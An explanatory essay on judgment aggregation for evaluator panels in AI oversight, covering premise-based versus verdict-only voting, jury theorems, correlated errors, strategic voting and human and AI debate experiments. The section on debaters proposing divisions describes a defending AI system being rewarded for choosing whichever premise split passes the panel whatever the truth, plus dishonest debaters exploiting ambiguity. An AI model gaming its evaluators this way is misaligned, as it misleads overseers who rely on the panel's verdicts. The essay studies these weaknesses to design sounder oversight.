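An evaluator who judges *k* premises independently, and is right about each with probability *p*, accepts a true compound claim with probability *p*ᵏ. This is above one half only if *p* exceeds 2^(−1/*k*), which is 0.707 for two premises, about 0.933 for ten and about 0.977 for thirty.

On long AI answers, evaluators who are good at checking single facts may still fall short of the threshold. Consider a biography with thirty atomic claims, all of them true, and three evaluators who judge each claim correctly 95 percent of the time. Each evaluator has only a 21 percent chance of accepting all thirty. A majority accepts every claim 80 percent of the time, but a majority judges the whole biography error-free only 12 percent of the time. The panel therefore contradicts itself in 69 percent of cases, accepting each claim but rejecting the biography as a whole (figures are rounded).

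Under verdict-only voting, this panel would report an error in 88 percent of flawless biographies and in nearly every flawed one, so the developer would learn very little from its verdict. Under premise-based voting, it would report an error in 20 percent of flawless biographies and miss a single false claim less than 1 percent of the time.

These figures assume that evaluators are as likely to reject a true claim as to accept a false one. But someone checking a biography may accept anything she has no reason to doubt. When every claim is true, a panel can contradict itself only if evaluators wrongly reject some claims. An evaluator who wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims has a 74 percent chance of accepting all thirty, so large panels of such evaluators would rarely contradict themselves. A developer can measure how often evaluators reject true claims by giving them some answers that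 experts have already confirmed.

### Evidence from real votes

These percentages all come from models, not from counts of real decisions. List points out that many groups never see their contradictions, because a group that votes only on the premises or only on the verdict doesn't collect the conflicting votes.

The real case List discusses is a 1990 referendum in California, which Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker had studied. Voters accepted two of three related environmental propositions and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 percent of the voters in the sample had chosen that combination. Nobody held a separate vote on the whole combination, but it would presumably have failed, producing a discursive dilemma. List calls this evidence anecdotal. It shows that majorities on connected questions can overlap very little, but not how often courts or evaluation panels contradict themselves.

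A developer can count contradictions by asking every evaluator about both premises. If the evaluators reason correctly, their answers show who would accept C, so the developer doesn't need a separate vote on the verdict. The models are useful before such data exist, and for deciding what to do when a contradiction appears.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic account of when a group is likely to be right. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, judge whether a claim is true. If each is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half but less than 1, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

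For three people, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*m* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.6, this gives *m* = 0.648. The majority verdict of eleven such people is right 75 percent of the time, and that of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time.

The theorem requires the question to have a right answer, which the patch questions do once the evaluators agree on what the claims mean. It also requires competence above one half. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2022) stress this condition in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, because below one half the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the group grows. If a misleading argument reduces each evaluator's competence to 0.4, the majority of a panel of eleven is right only 25 percent of the time.

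Evaluators can differ in competence, but a simple majority is then no longer the best rule. Abramowitz and colleagues study academic peer review, where a paper has only a few reviewers and some are much better than others. In their example, five reviewers have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A majority vote is right 82 percent of the time, less often than the best reviewer alone. The most accurate rule weights each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the reviewer's competence. In this example, the best reviewer's weight exceeds the other four combined.

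### Accuracy in each situation

In *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), Bovens and Rabinowicz used the jury theorem to compare the two voting methods. Their example has the same structure as the patch: a university department grants tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research.

Regardless of the probabilities, premise-based voting approves every patch that verdict-only voting approves, because a majority that accepts C also accepts P and Q. It also approves the patches on which the majorities contradict one another. These extra approvals are errors only when the patch isn't ready, so choosing between the methods means deciding how many more bad patches to accept in order to reject fewer good ones.

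The exact trade-off depends on which premises are true. If both are true, premise-based voting is right only when the majority is right about both, which has probability *m*². If only one is true, it is wrong only when the majority correctly accepts that premise and wrongly accepts the other, which has probability *m*(1 − *m*). If neither is true, it is wrong only when the majority wrongly accepts both, which has probability (1 − *m*)².

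For verdict-only voting, the same reasoning applies to each evaluator before anyone counts the votes. She votes correctly on C with probability *p*² if both premises are true, 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) if one is, and 1 − (1 − *p*)² if neither is. Putting that number in place of *p* in the formula for a majority of three gives the panel's accuracy. With *p* = 0.6, the results are:

| Truth about the patch | Premise-based voting | Verdict-only voting |
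|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true | 0.420 | 0.295 |
| Only P true | 0.772 | 0.855 |
| Only Q true | 0.772 | 0.855 |
| Neither true | 0.876 | 0.931 |
| Average, if all four are equally likely | 0.710 | 0.734 |

Verdict-only voting has the better average on this panel, but the order changes as the panel grows.

| Number of evaluators | Premise-based voting | Verdict-only voting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.734 |
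| 5 | 0.733 | 0.758 |
| 7 | 0.752 | 0.770 |
| 9 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
| 11 | 0.784 | 0.776 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.75 |

Premise-based voting overtakes verdict-only voting at eleven evaluators and becomes almost perfect as the panel grows, because the jury theorem applies to each premise separately. The theorem doesn't help verdict-only voting when the patch is ready, because each evaluator then has only a 36 percent chance of accepting C. A large panel that votes on the verdict rejects every patch, good or bad. That is the right decision in three of the four situations, so the panel's accuracy approaches 0.75.

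A developer could get the same 0.75 accuracy by rejecting every patch unread, and both methods do worse than that with three evaluators. Small differences in average accuracy mean little when neither method beats rejecting everything. Rejecting everything is no use to a developer who wants to merge good patches, but the comparison shows that three evaluators with competence 0.6 provide too little information under either method.

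### What a contradiction says about the patch

We can also use Ana, Ben and Cleo's votes to calculate the probability that this particular patch is ready. Suppose again that each premise is as likely to be true as false beforehand. A two-to-one vote for P is a net lead of one vote, so P is true with probability *p*. The same holds for Q. Since the errors are independent, the patch is ready with probability *p*².

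At *p* = 0.6, *p*² is 36 percent, and verdict-only voting is more likely to be right. At *p* = 0.8, *p*² is 64 percent, as calculated earlier. A panel of three should therefore trust its premise votes only if its members' competence is above 0.707. The three votes on C add no information here, because each evaluator derived her vote from her views on P and Q.

Panel size matters because larger panels can have larger majorities. The earlier panel of seven accepted each premise by five to two, a lead of three votes. At *p* = 0.6, the odds for each premise are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the probability that the patch is ready is 0.60. The panel of nine accepted P by six to three but Q by only five to four, so the probability is 0.46. Both results agree with the closest consistent answers, but this depends on the evaluators' competence. At *p* = 0.7, the probability for the panel of nine rises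 to 0.65, so the distance-based rule is probably wrong to reject the patch.

The better method also depends on how often patches meet each condition, which the developer can estimate from previous experience. If each condition holds for 80 percent of the patches that reach the panel, independently of the other, three evaluators with competence 0.6 are right 55 percent of the time under premise-based voting and 50 percent under verdict-only voting. For such a panel, premise-based voting is better whenever each condition holds more than about 62 percent of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz also conclude that, in general, verdict-only voting does best when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and the conditions often fail.

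They also find that premise-based voting is better across most of the range they examined. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* summarises later work as reaching the same conclusion, including a comparison by de Clippel and Eliaz that allows evaluators to differ in accuracy. But these results don't show how often the exceptions occur in real panels. They may be common in AI evaluation, which often uses about three people for each item, and where debate is meant for questions that people find hard. If the three evaluators are highly competent, the choice of method hardly affects accuracy. With *p* = 0.8 and equally likely situations, premise-based voting is right 90 percent of the time and verdict-only voting 89 percent.

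### Right verdicts for the right reasons

Sometimes two mistakes about the premises produce a correct verdict. Suppose a patch fixes the bug but breaks another feature. If a panel decides that the patch leaves the bug in place but breaks nothing else, it correctly rejects the patch but sends the patch's author to look for the wrong fault.

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise-based voting is always at least as good as verdict-only voting when only correctly reasoned verdicts count. Verdict-only voting passes this test if a majority of evaluators are each right about both premises, and then the majority on each premise is right too. But the majorities on each premise can also be right when they consist of different people, as would happen with Ana, Ben and Cleo if the patch were ready.

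With three evaluators and *p* = 0.6, premise-based voting gets both premises right 42 percent of the time, whatever the truth about the patch. A majority of evaluators each get both premises right only 30 percent of the time. When one premise is false, verdict-only voting is right 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for premise-based voting, but in most of those correct verdicts, fewer than a majority of evaluators judged both premises correctly.

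Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, argue that this comparison is unfair to the alternative. Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as a failure when no set of judgments has an absolute majority, although a panel could then choose the most common set. Hartmann and Sprenger therefore compare premise-based voting with a rule that does this and breaks ties by a fixed order of evaluators.

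On the panel of three, this change raises the alternative's success rate from 30 to 39 percent. If all three evaluators submit different forms and one is correct, the tie-break picks the correct one a third of the time. Premise-based voting still does better, at 42 percent, but the gap is much smaller. Hartmann and Sprenger prove that, under their assumptions about competence and independence, premise-based voting is more likely to get both the premises and the conclusion right than any other procedure in a large class.

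Hartmann and Sprenger don't claim that the reasons for a decision always matter. If a city council rejects a proposed harbour because it expects a loss, and later learns that the harbour would have been profitable but would have damaged a marine reserve, its decision was still correct. Wrong reasons matter when someone can appeal against them, as a rejected job applicant can, or when they damage the reputation of the person who gave them. They give the example of a journal referee who rightly recommends rejecting a paper but attacks a sound argument and misses the real flaws.

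A panel's correct reasons matter most when the developer returns them to the patch's author or trains on separate labels for each premise. A developer who only needs to decide whether to merge the patch can count all correct verdicts, even if the evaluators reached them for the wrong reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that some philosophers regard any true belief from a reliable method as knowledge, and on that view verdict-only voting can sometimes give a group more knowledge than premise-based voting.

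### Giving the verdict some weight

The distance-based rule counts votes on both the premises and the verdict, so it could combine the advantages of premise-based and verdict-only voting. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) tested this by varying *w*, the weight given to disagreement about the verdict, from 0 (premise-based voting) through 1 (the ordinary distance-based rule) to very large values (verdict-only voting).

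The competence that a large panel needs can be calculated from the expected majorities. If the patch is ready, each premise has an expected lead of 2*p* − 1, as a share of the panel, and C has an expected deficit of 1 − 2*p*². The rule correctly approves the patch if overturning the vote on C costs less than overturning the vote on a premise:

*w*(1 − 2*p*²) < 2*p* − 1

With *w* = 1, this becomes *p*² + *p* > 1, which requires *p* to be above about 0.618. The threshold is 0.5 for premise-based voting and 0.707 for verdict-only voting. At a competence of 0.65, for example, a large panel approves good patches under the ordinary distance-based rule but rejects them all under verdict-only voting.

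Hartmann and colleagues find that premise-based voting approves too many bad patches when evaluators are few and their competence is low, because a majority then often accepts a false premise by chance. Giving more weight to the verdict improves accuracy in those cases. But on panels of three or five, the ordinary distance-based rule always reaches the same verdict as verdict-only voting, because every contradiction ends in a tie and Hartmann and colleagues count ties as a no.

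A developer who fears bad patches more than missed good ones doesn't necessarily need a high *w* or verdict-only voting, which also rejects many good patches. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with eleven evaluators, a competence of 0.7 and a 70 percent chance that each premise is true. A correct decision earned 1 point, a wrong rejection earned nothing, and a wrong approval lost half a point or a full point. In both cases, premise-based voting had the highest expected score, and the score fell as *w* rose. The result covers moderate penalties on a fairly large panel and doesn't extend to a patch that could endanger patients.

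### When evaluators share mistakes

Everything so far assumes that evaluators make their mistakes independently. In practice, they may read the same misleading argument, misunderstand the same guideline or lack the same expertise. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two evaluators' being right, so that 0 means no linear connection and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Across many claims, the share of the panel that is right then has the variance:

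*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] ÷ *n*

If *ρ* is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows and the share of correct votes settles at *p*, which is why majority votes become reliable in large panels. If *ρ* is positive, the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. Measured by variance, *n* evaluators are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.2, a hundred evaluators are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 5.

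Accuracy depends on how shared mistakes occur as well as on the variance. Suppose evaluators are right 75 percent of the time on three quarters of all claims, but only 15 percent of the time on the rest, where something misleads most of them. Their average competence is still 0.6, and *ρ* is about 0.28. The majority verdict of a large group is right on nearly all the straightforward claims and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy on each premise approaches 75 percent instead of 100 percent.

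This removes the advantage that premise-based voting had on large panels. If P and Q are misleading independently of each other and all four situations are equally likely, the accuracy of both premise-based and verdict-only voting approaches 78 percent. In the earlier comparison, which had the same average competence, premise-based voting approached 100 percent and verdict-only voting approached 75 percent. When the patch is ready and both premises are straightforward, 0.75², or 56 percent, of evaluators accept C, so the majorities agree. When a premise is misleading, the panel gets it wrong under either method.

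Evaluators can also share mistakes because they copy one another. Suppose each member of a large panel has competence 0.6 but copies Ana's answer with some fixed probability. When Ana is wrong, the majority can still be right only if more than half the panel reaches the right answer independently, which requires fewer than one in six members to copy her. Discussion before a vote can spread useful evidence, but it makes shared mistakes more likely if members defer to a confident colleague.

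One evaluator's mistakes can also be linked to each other, as in the earlier example of evaluators who misread a patch. Hartmann and colleagues add that people may reason from the verdict back to the premises. List shows that the two voting methods always agree if each evaluator is either right about both premises or wrong about both. Each evaluator's competence on C is then *p* instead of *p*², and the ordinary jury theorem applies to verdict-only voting. The figures for long answers would also change, since an evaluator who understands the subject may judge all thirty claims correctly.

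Most recent evidence on shared mistakes, including the work of Balasubramanian and colleagues, comes from panels of language models, not people. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether answers to mathematical, scientific and general questions were correct. Each judge saw a reference answer, and each configuration produced 64,824 judgments. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time. Taking majority votes in all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges improved accuracy by only 0.06 percent.

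If three judges were each right 89 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 97 percent of the time. The models' majority did not show this improvement, which suggests that they fail on many of the same items. Laddha and colleagues also had three judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own over several rounds, and accuracy fell in every configuration they tested. These judges were AI systems deciding whether an answer matched a reference, so their results don't give a value of *ρ* for people judging a debate. To estimate that value, a developer needs several people to judge the same items independently, including some with known correct answers.

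## Whether evaluators or debaters can steer the result

All the accuracy figures so far assume that evaluators report what they believe and that nobody chose the premises to get a particular verdict. Both assumptions can fail, and when they do, premise-based voting is more vulnerable than verdict-only voting.

### A false answer on a premise

With the opening votes, the panel approves the patch under premise-based voting. Ben believes that the patch fixes the bug but breaks another feature, and he wants the panel to reject it. If he answers honestly, Ana and Cleo outvote him on Q and the developer merges the patch. So he votes no on P as well, against his own belief. Only Ana now supports P, so it fails two to one and the panel rejects the patch.

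Ben gets the verdict he wanted, but the panel has now recorded that the patch leaves the bug in place and breaks nothing else. He believes the opposite about both premises. The support team keeps the bug report open, and the patch's author looks for a fault in code that Ben thinks is fine.

Cleo could do the same by voting no on Q. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List point out that people in this position do best to vote no on every premise. A no vote can never help the patch pass and sometimes blocks it, so Ben doesn't need to know how the others will vote, and hiding the evaluators' answers from one another does little to prevent this. Ana gains nothing by answering falsely, because she wants the patch approved and already says yes to both premises.

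Dietrich and List call a rule *manipulable* if an evaluator who disagrees with the panel on some claim could change the panel's verdict on that claim to match her own by submitting a different form. They prove that, under universal domain, a rule is not manipulable exactly when it satisfies independence and monotonicity.

One half of the proof is that if both conditions hold, Ben's answers on P and Q can't affect the panel's judgment on C, and a false answer on C can only push that judgment away from his own.

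An evaluator can sometimes manipulate a rule that violates independence or monotonicity. If a rule violates independence, there are two profiles in which every evaluator gives the same answer on some claim C, but the panel's judgments on C differ. If we replace the forms in one profile with those in the other, one evaluator at a time, the panel's judgment on C changes at some step, although the evaluator whose form changed gave the same answer on C both times. The panel disagrees with her either before or after that step, and she could have made it agree with her by submitting her other form. If a rule violates monotonicity, an extra vote for a claim can make the panel drop it, so a supporter can sometimes get the claim accepted by voting against it.

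Verdict-only voting passes this test because the panel votes only on C, only those votes count, and another no vote never helps the patch. Ben does best by voting no, which matches his actual judgment. The unanimity rule also passes, but it gives every evaluator a veto.

Even the unanimity rule is available only while the definition of "ready" is fixed. If the panel also votes on whether "ready" means P and Q, the agenda becomes totally blocked. Dietrich and List show that a non-manipulable rule with complete and consistent output must then be a dictatorship, provided that every claim that could be true or false can pass or fail depending on the votes. This result is the judgment-aggregation counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting in elections.

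The distance-based rule violates independence, so it can also be manipulated. For the earlier panel of seven, the rule's result was approval of the patch. If one of the two evaluators who accept only P votes no on P as well, approval ties with rejection, and a developer who counts ties against the patch will reject it.

Endriss and colleagues proved that deciding whether an evaluator can gain by misreporting under premise-based voting is among the hardest problems in NP. They assume that she wants the panel's whole set of judgments to be as close as possible to her own, and their proof uses compound claims with complicated logical links. But an evaluator who wants to defeat a verdict that requires every premise to hold can vote no on every premise without calculating anything.

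### What evaluators want

An opportunity to manipulate matters only if someone wants to use it. Dietrich and List's theorem on honest voting assumes that each evaluator wants the panel to agree with her. More exactly, she must like one possible panel record at least as well as another if it matches her judgments everywhere the other does. They give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but wants the group to deny it, because a yes would raise his taxes. No voting rule that gives his vote any influence will make him honest. Similarly, an evaluator with a financial interest in the patch could vote yes on C while thinking the patch unready.

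Ben's motive is different and could be respectable, since he wants to keep a broken feature away from users. Verdict-only voting removes his reason to lie because an honest vote serves that aim.

Premise-based voting also rewards honesty if evaluators care only about the premises. A reviewer might do so because her finding on P will guide later decisions, whatever happens to this patch. Dietrich and List call such people *reason-oriented*, and they call people who care only about the verdict *outcome-oriented*. In their view, which motive a given setting produces is an empirical question.

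If everyone is outcome-oriented, the two voting methods give the same verdict. Those who think the patch is ready vote yes on both premises, and everyone else votes no on both. Each premise then gets the same votes that C would have received. Ana, Ben and Cleo would reject P, Q and the patch, each by two to one.

This would remove most of what a large panel gains from voting on premises. In the earlier comparison, the accuracy of a panel of 101 evaluators with a competence of 0.6 would fall from 98 to 75 percent, the same as under verdict-only voting. On a panel of three, accuracy would rise slightly, but the votes on P and Q would no longer reflect what the evaluators think about them.

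Paid raters may not care about the verdict. When researchers at OpenAI considered using workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge debates, they worried that the workers would rush. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that these workers try to finish as fast as possible, even after screening. Such raters have no reason to lie about P, but they also have little reason to check it. Strategic voting is a more realistic worry with expert reviewers, safety auditors or colleagues of the patch's author, who are affected by the decision.

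Pay can also give raters a reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose the developer pays a bonus when the panel's verdict proves right. Ben expects the patch to fail, so he expects to earn more by voting no on P. If the bonus instead depends on whether his own answer on each premise matches a later test, he does best by answering honestly on P. A bonus for agreeing with the other raters would give him a reason to guess their answers.

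Blind assignment addresses a different motive from Ben's. If the developer allocates patches at random and hides who wrote them, a rater can't favour a friend or punish a competitor. But Ben forms his view of the patch by reading it, so hiding the author's name doesn't affect him. The developer could also have one group judge P and another judge Q. Someone who sees only the evidence on P, and finds the bug fixed, doesn't have Ben's reason to say otherwise. However, nobody then judges the patch as a whole, so the developer can't see when most people would have rejected it.

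### Choosing the premises

Whoever writes the questions can steer the result even when every evaluator is honest. Let S be the claim that P and Q are either both true or both false. "P and S" is true in the same cases as "P and Q", so the question writer can use either pair as the premises of C.

| | P: fixes the reported bug | Q: breaks nothing else | S: P and Q are both true or both false | C: ready to merge |
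|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

The panel finds the patch ready if it votes on P and Q. If it votes on P and S instead, it rejects S and finds the patch not ready, although no evaluator has changed a judgment. Its answers on P and S also imply that the patch breaks something, which two of the three evaluators deny.

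Equivalent sets of premises can be equally natural, even though S looks contrived as a question about a patch. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) adapts an example from the German parliament's 1991 debate on leaving Bonn for Berlin. One could ask whether the parliament should move and whether the government should move, or whether the parliament should move and whether the two should be in the same city. Parliament did consider a motion against separating them. In software, a reviewer might ask whether an app uses a new data format and whether its server does, or whether the app uses it and whether the server matches the app.

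Choosing different premises can also change a group's answer from no to yes. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2016) imagines a central bank board whose chair wants it to predict inflation, though two of its three members don't expect any. Instead of asking about inflation directly, the chair asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. A different majority says yes to each question, so the board predicts inflation.

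When a claim C is equivalent to several premises joined by "and", the choice of premises can overturn a majority against C but not a majority for it. Everyone who accepts C must accept each premise, so a majority for C ensures a majority for every premise.

Even a unanimous verdict can be overturned, however. Suppose one evaluator thinks the patch only breaks something, another thinks it only leaves the bug in place, and a third thinks it does both. All three reject the patch, and P and Q each fail by two to one. An advocate for merging could still argue by elimination, asking the panel to vote on these three possibilities one at a time. Each evaluator accepts only one of them, so the panel rules out each by two to one. If none of them holds, the patch has no fault, and the panel approves it.

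On an odd-numbered panel, this method works unless more than half the evaluators share the same objection. In that case, every valid division includes at least one premise that conflicts with the objection, and the majority will vote that premise down. But the advocate can also split a shared objection into narrower ones, since two people who agree that the patch breaks something may disagree about whether it breaks the login page or the search function.

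Changing the voting rule won't remove the problem without serious drawbacks. Dietrich proves that if the choice of questions must never change the panel's judgments, including those that merely follow from its answers, then for any list of two or more distinct questions, the rule must either be a dictatorship or give the same answers whatever the votes.

Cariani and colleagues require only that equivalent ways of posing the whole problem lead to equivalent results. If the output must be complete and consistent, the panel has to adopt some member's complete form each time, provided there are enough basic claims (three are enough for a panel of three to six). Choosing the most common form meets the requirement, but ties force the panel to favour somebody or leave the question open. Such a rule is also vulnerable to strategic voting unless it is a dictatorship.

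### When a debater proposes the division

In a recursive debate, the system defending a claim chooses how to divide it. In the earlier example, the system arguing for merging wins if it divides C into P and Q, but loses if it divides C into P and S, because its opponent disputes S. Training would reward the defending system for finding the division that passes, whether or not the patch works. This application to AI debate is inferred from voting theory, but an older set of trials with human debaters shows that control over how an argument is divided can mislead even a single judge.

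Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran these trials at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people standing in for the AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates in free text didn't work reliably, even with able judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater often divided the problem wrongly, then made claims that were each true but together led to a false answer. The debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack this division and couldn't propose another.

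Ambiguous wording caused trouble too. In one puzzle, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases (it pushes more water aside), so the tub overflows. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it doesn't. The debater could switch between the two meanings of "displacement" depending on which step came under attack.

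In a panel of judges, the same ambiguity can produce a discursive dilemma. Suppose one judge takes "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone. She accepts that its displacement increases but denies that this makes the tub overflow. A second judge includes the air, so he denies that displacement increases but agrees that an increase would make the tub overflow. A third doesn't notice the ambiguity and accepts both steps. Each step passes by two to one, though only the third judge believes the conclusion.

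The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the reply to the judge. The copy can't adjust its answer to what came later. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater can attack the step from that claim to the conclusion about the overflow. Both debaters also had to build their arguments at the same time, and each could object either to a particular claim or to the overall structure of the other's argument. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, though human debaters can only approximate an earlier copy of themselves.

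An objection to the structure exposes a division that doesn't support the conclusion. It wouldn't help against P and Q or the argument by elimination, since both are logically sound. There, the opponent needs the right to propose a different division, such as P and S. If the panel's votes on the two divisions lead to different verdicts, the developer knows that the result depends on the choice of premises, but someone still has to decide which division counts.

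Fixing the premises before the debate stops either system from tailoring them to the panel's disagreements. This is practical for patches, because the same two questions apply to all of them, but less practical for the unfamiliar problems that debate is meant to handle. It also lets the developer decide how to frame the question. Cariani and colleagues note that a group may have neither an agreed list of premises nor anyone with the authority to impose one, in which case the contest shifts to which questions to ask.

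The developer should settle the voting method in advance as well. In two experiments, Bonnefon found that presenting the same kind of judgments in positive or negative terms could reverse people's preferred procedure and greatly change the collective judgment they endorsed. Kornhauser and Sager's metavote, in which a court chooses its method case by case, may be open to the same influence.

The separate vote on C, which served earlier as a warning, is also the simplest check on a debater's division. It would catch the argument by elimination, because all three evaluators would vote no on C. But if the vote on C always prevailed, the panel would be using verdict-only voting. If the vote only serves as a warning, it can raise too many: a large panel whose members each have a competence of 0.6 and make independent errors contradicts itself on almost every patch that is ready, so nearly all of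 those patches would need a second look. Training against a panel can also lead a system to errors that the panel's members share, and a vote on the verdict won't reveal those.

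## What panels of human judges have done with AI debates

Several people have to judge the same debate to show whether judges share mistakes, but most experiments on AI debate use one judge at a time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (accepted at NeurIPS), Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also combined people's answers by voting and let judges discuss the debates with each other.

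The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as laboratory nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each one, they wrote ten pairs of statements on narrower subtopics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

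Participants first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again. Carro and colleagues call people who first chose the true general claim *grounded* and the others *erroneous*. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of each and analysed the decisions of 507 people.

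| Who decided | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majorities in 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted votes in the same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| 127 judges who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| 105 judges who then talked to two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

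Among the single judges, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one, and 4 switched the other way. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the two statements, chosen at random. Their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

### What voting added

To produce the voting figures, Carro and colleagues formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate in the single-judge experiment or in either discussion experiment, then counted the votes they had already cast. These people never met as a panel of three and did not know that anyone would combine their votes.

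Both voting methods improved significantly after the debate, but the difference between them was tiny. Majority voting was right in 45 of the 72 groups and confidence-weighted voting in 47.

The first two rows of the table also don't compare one judge with three, because they cover different people. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, 190 of 324 judges (58.6 percent) were right after the debate. If three such judges made independent mistakes, the jury theorem predicts that their majority would be right 62.8 percent of the time, almost exactly the observed 62.5 percent. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with judges who share most of their mistakes. The rise from 43.1 to 62.5 percent thus came mainly from the debate, and voting may have added about four points.

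The judges' earlier beliefs made a much larger difference. After the debate, the majority was right 83 percent of the time in groups where most judges had first believed the true general claim, compared with 42 percent, up from 19 percent, in groups where most had first believed the false one. Carro and colleagues had 36 groups of each kind, and the overall accuracy depends on that even mix. If most judges had first believed the false claim in three quarters of the groups, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of 52 percent.

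Discussion after the debate made judges more confident but no more accurate. Groups of two to four judges met in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Six judges switched to the true statement and seven to the false one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other discussion experiment, each person talked to two language models that argued for opposite statements, and the small gain in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

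Carro and colleagues call their results with several judges preliminary. They also note that no domain experts checked the statements and that the debaters defended assigned positions. The results therefore show how judges respond to ordinary arguments, but not how they would respond to a system that had learned which false claims a panel is most likely to believe.

### Panels of language models

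Carro and colleagues also tested panels of language models, which gained less from debate than people did. To imitate human disagreement, they instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief. Majority votes of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 50.5 percent of the time before the debate and 53.8 percent after it, and panels of seven were not reliably more accurate. When three copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion, mostly because panels that began with a grounded majority went wrong. Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven that combined different models with made-up personal backgrounds, where it rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The models may have been following instructions rather than changing their minds, so these results don't show how people would behave.

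### Winners and scores

Other researchers have measured how well AI systems argue by asking several people to judge the same debate. In *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024), three experienced judges used verdict-only voting. Each voted for a win, a loss or a tie, and the majority decided.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) collected more detailed judgments. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five people independently named a winner for each debate and scored 11 qualities, such as clarity, evidence and originality, from 0 to 100.

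The model won 51.2 percent of the time. The researchers seem to have counted each vote separately, because 51.2 percent is exactly 256 of the 500 individual votes, whereas counting majority verdicts in 100 debates would give a whole-number percentage. Counting votes separately preserves the size of each majority, as the fractional reward did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

The scores favoured the model somewhat more than the votes did. The model generally scored higher than the human debaters on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, but it won only about half the votes. Totals across 100 debates can't show whether the side with the higher average scores ever lost the vote. To find out, researchers would have to compare scores and votes within each debate.

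Such a mismatch still wouldn't be a discursive dilemma, because no rule connects the 11 scores to the winner the way the definition of "ready" connects P and Q to C. A rater may, without contradicting herself, think one side was clearer and more original but vote for the other because its main argument was right.

Other sets of ratings have the same limitation. In *R-Debater* (2025), 20 members of a university debating association chose which system they preferred and rated the systems on six qualities. *Debatrix* (2024) describes PanelBench, a collection of human debates, some of which have separate votes on qualities such as argument and language. Researchers could use such data to study how people get from particular judgments to an overall one, but they would first need to know what rule, if any, the judges were following.

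### Errors that judges share

Judges can make the same mistake because of what they believed before the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics on factual claims about the disease. Each person judged alone, reading arguments from two copies of GPT-4o and asking them questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and both groups gained about seven percentage points.

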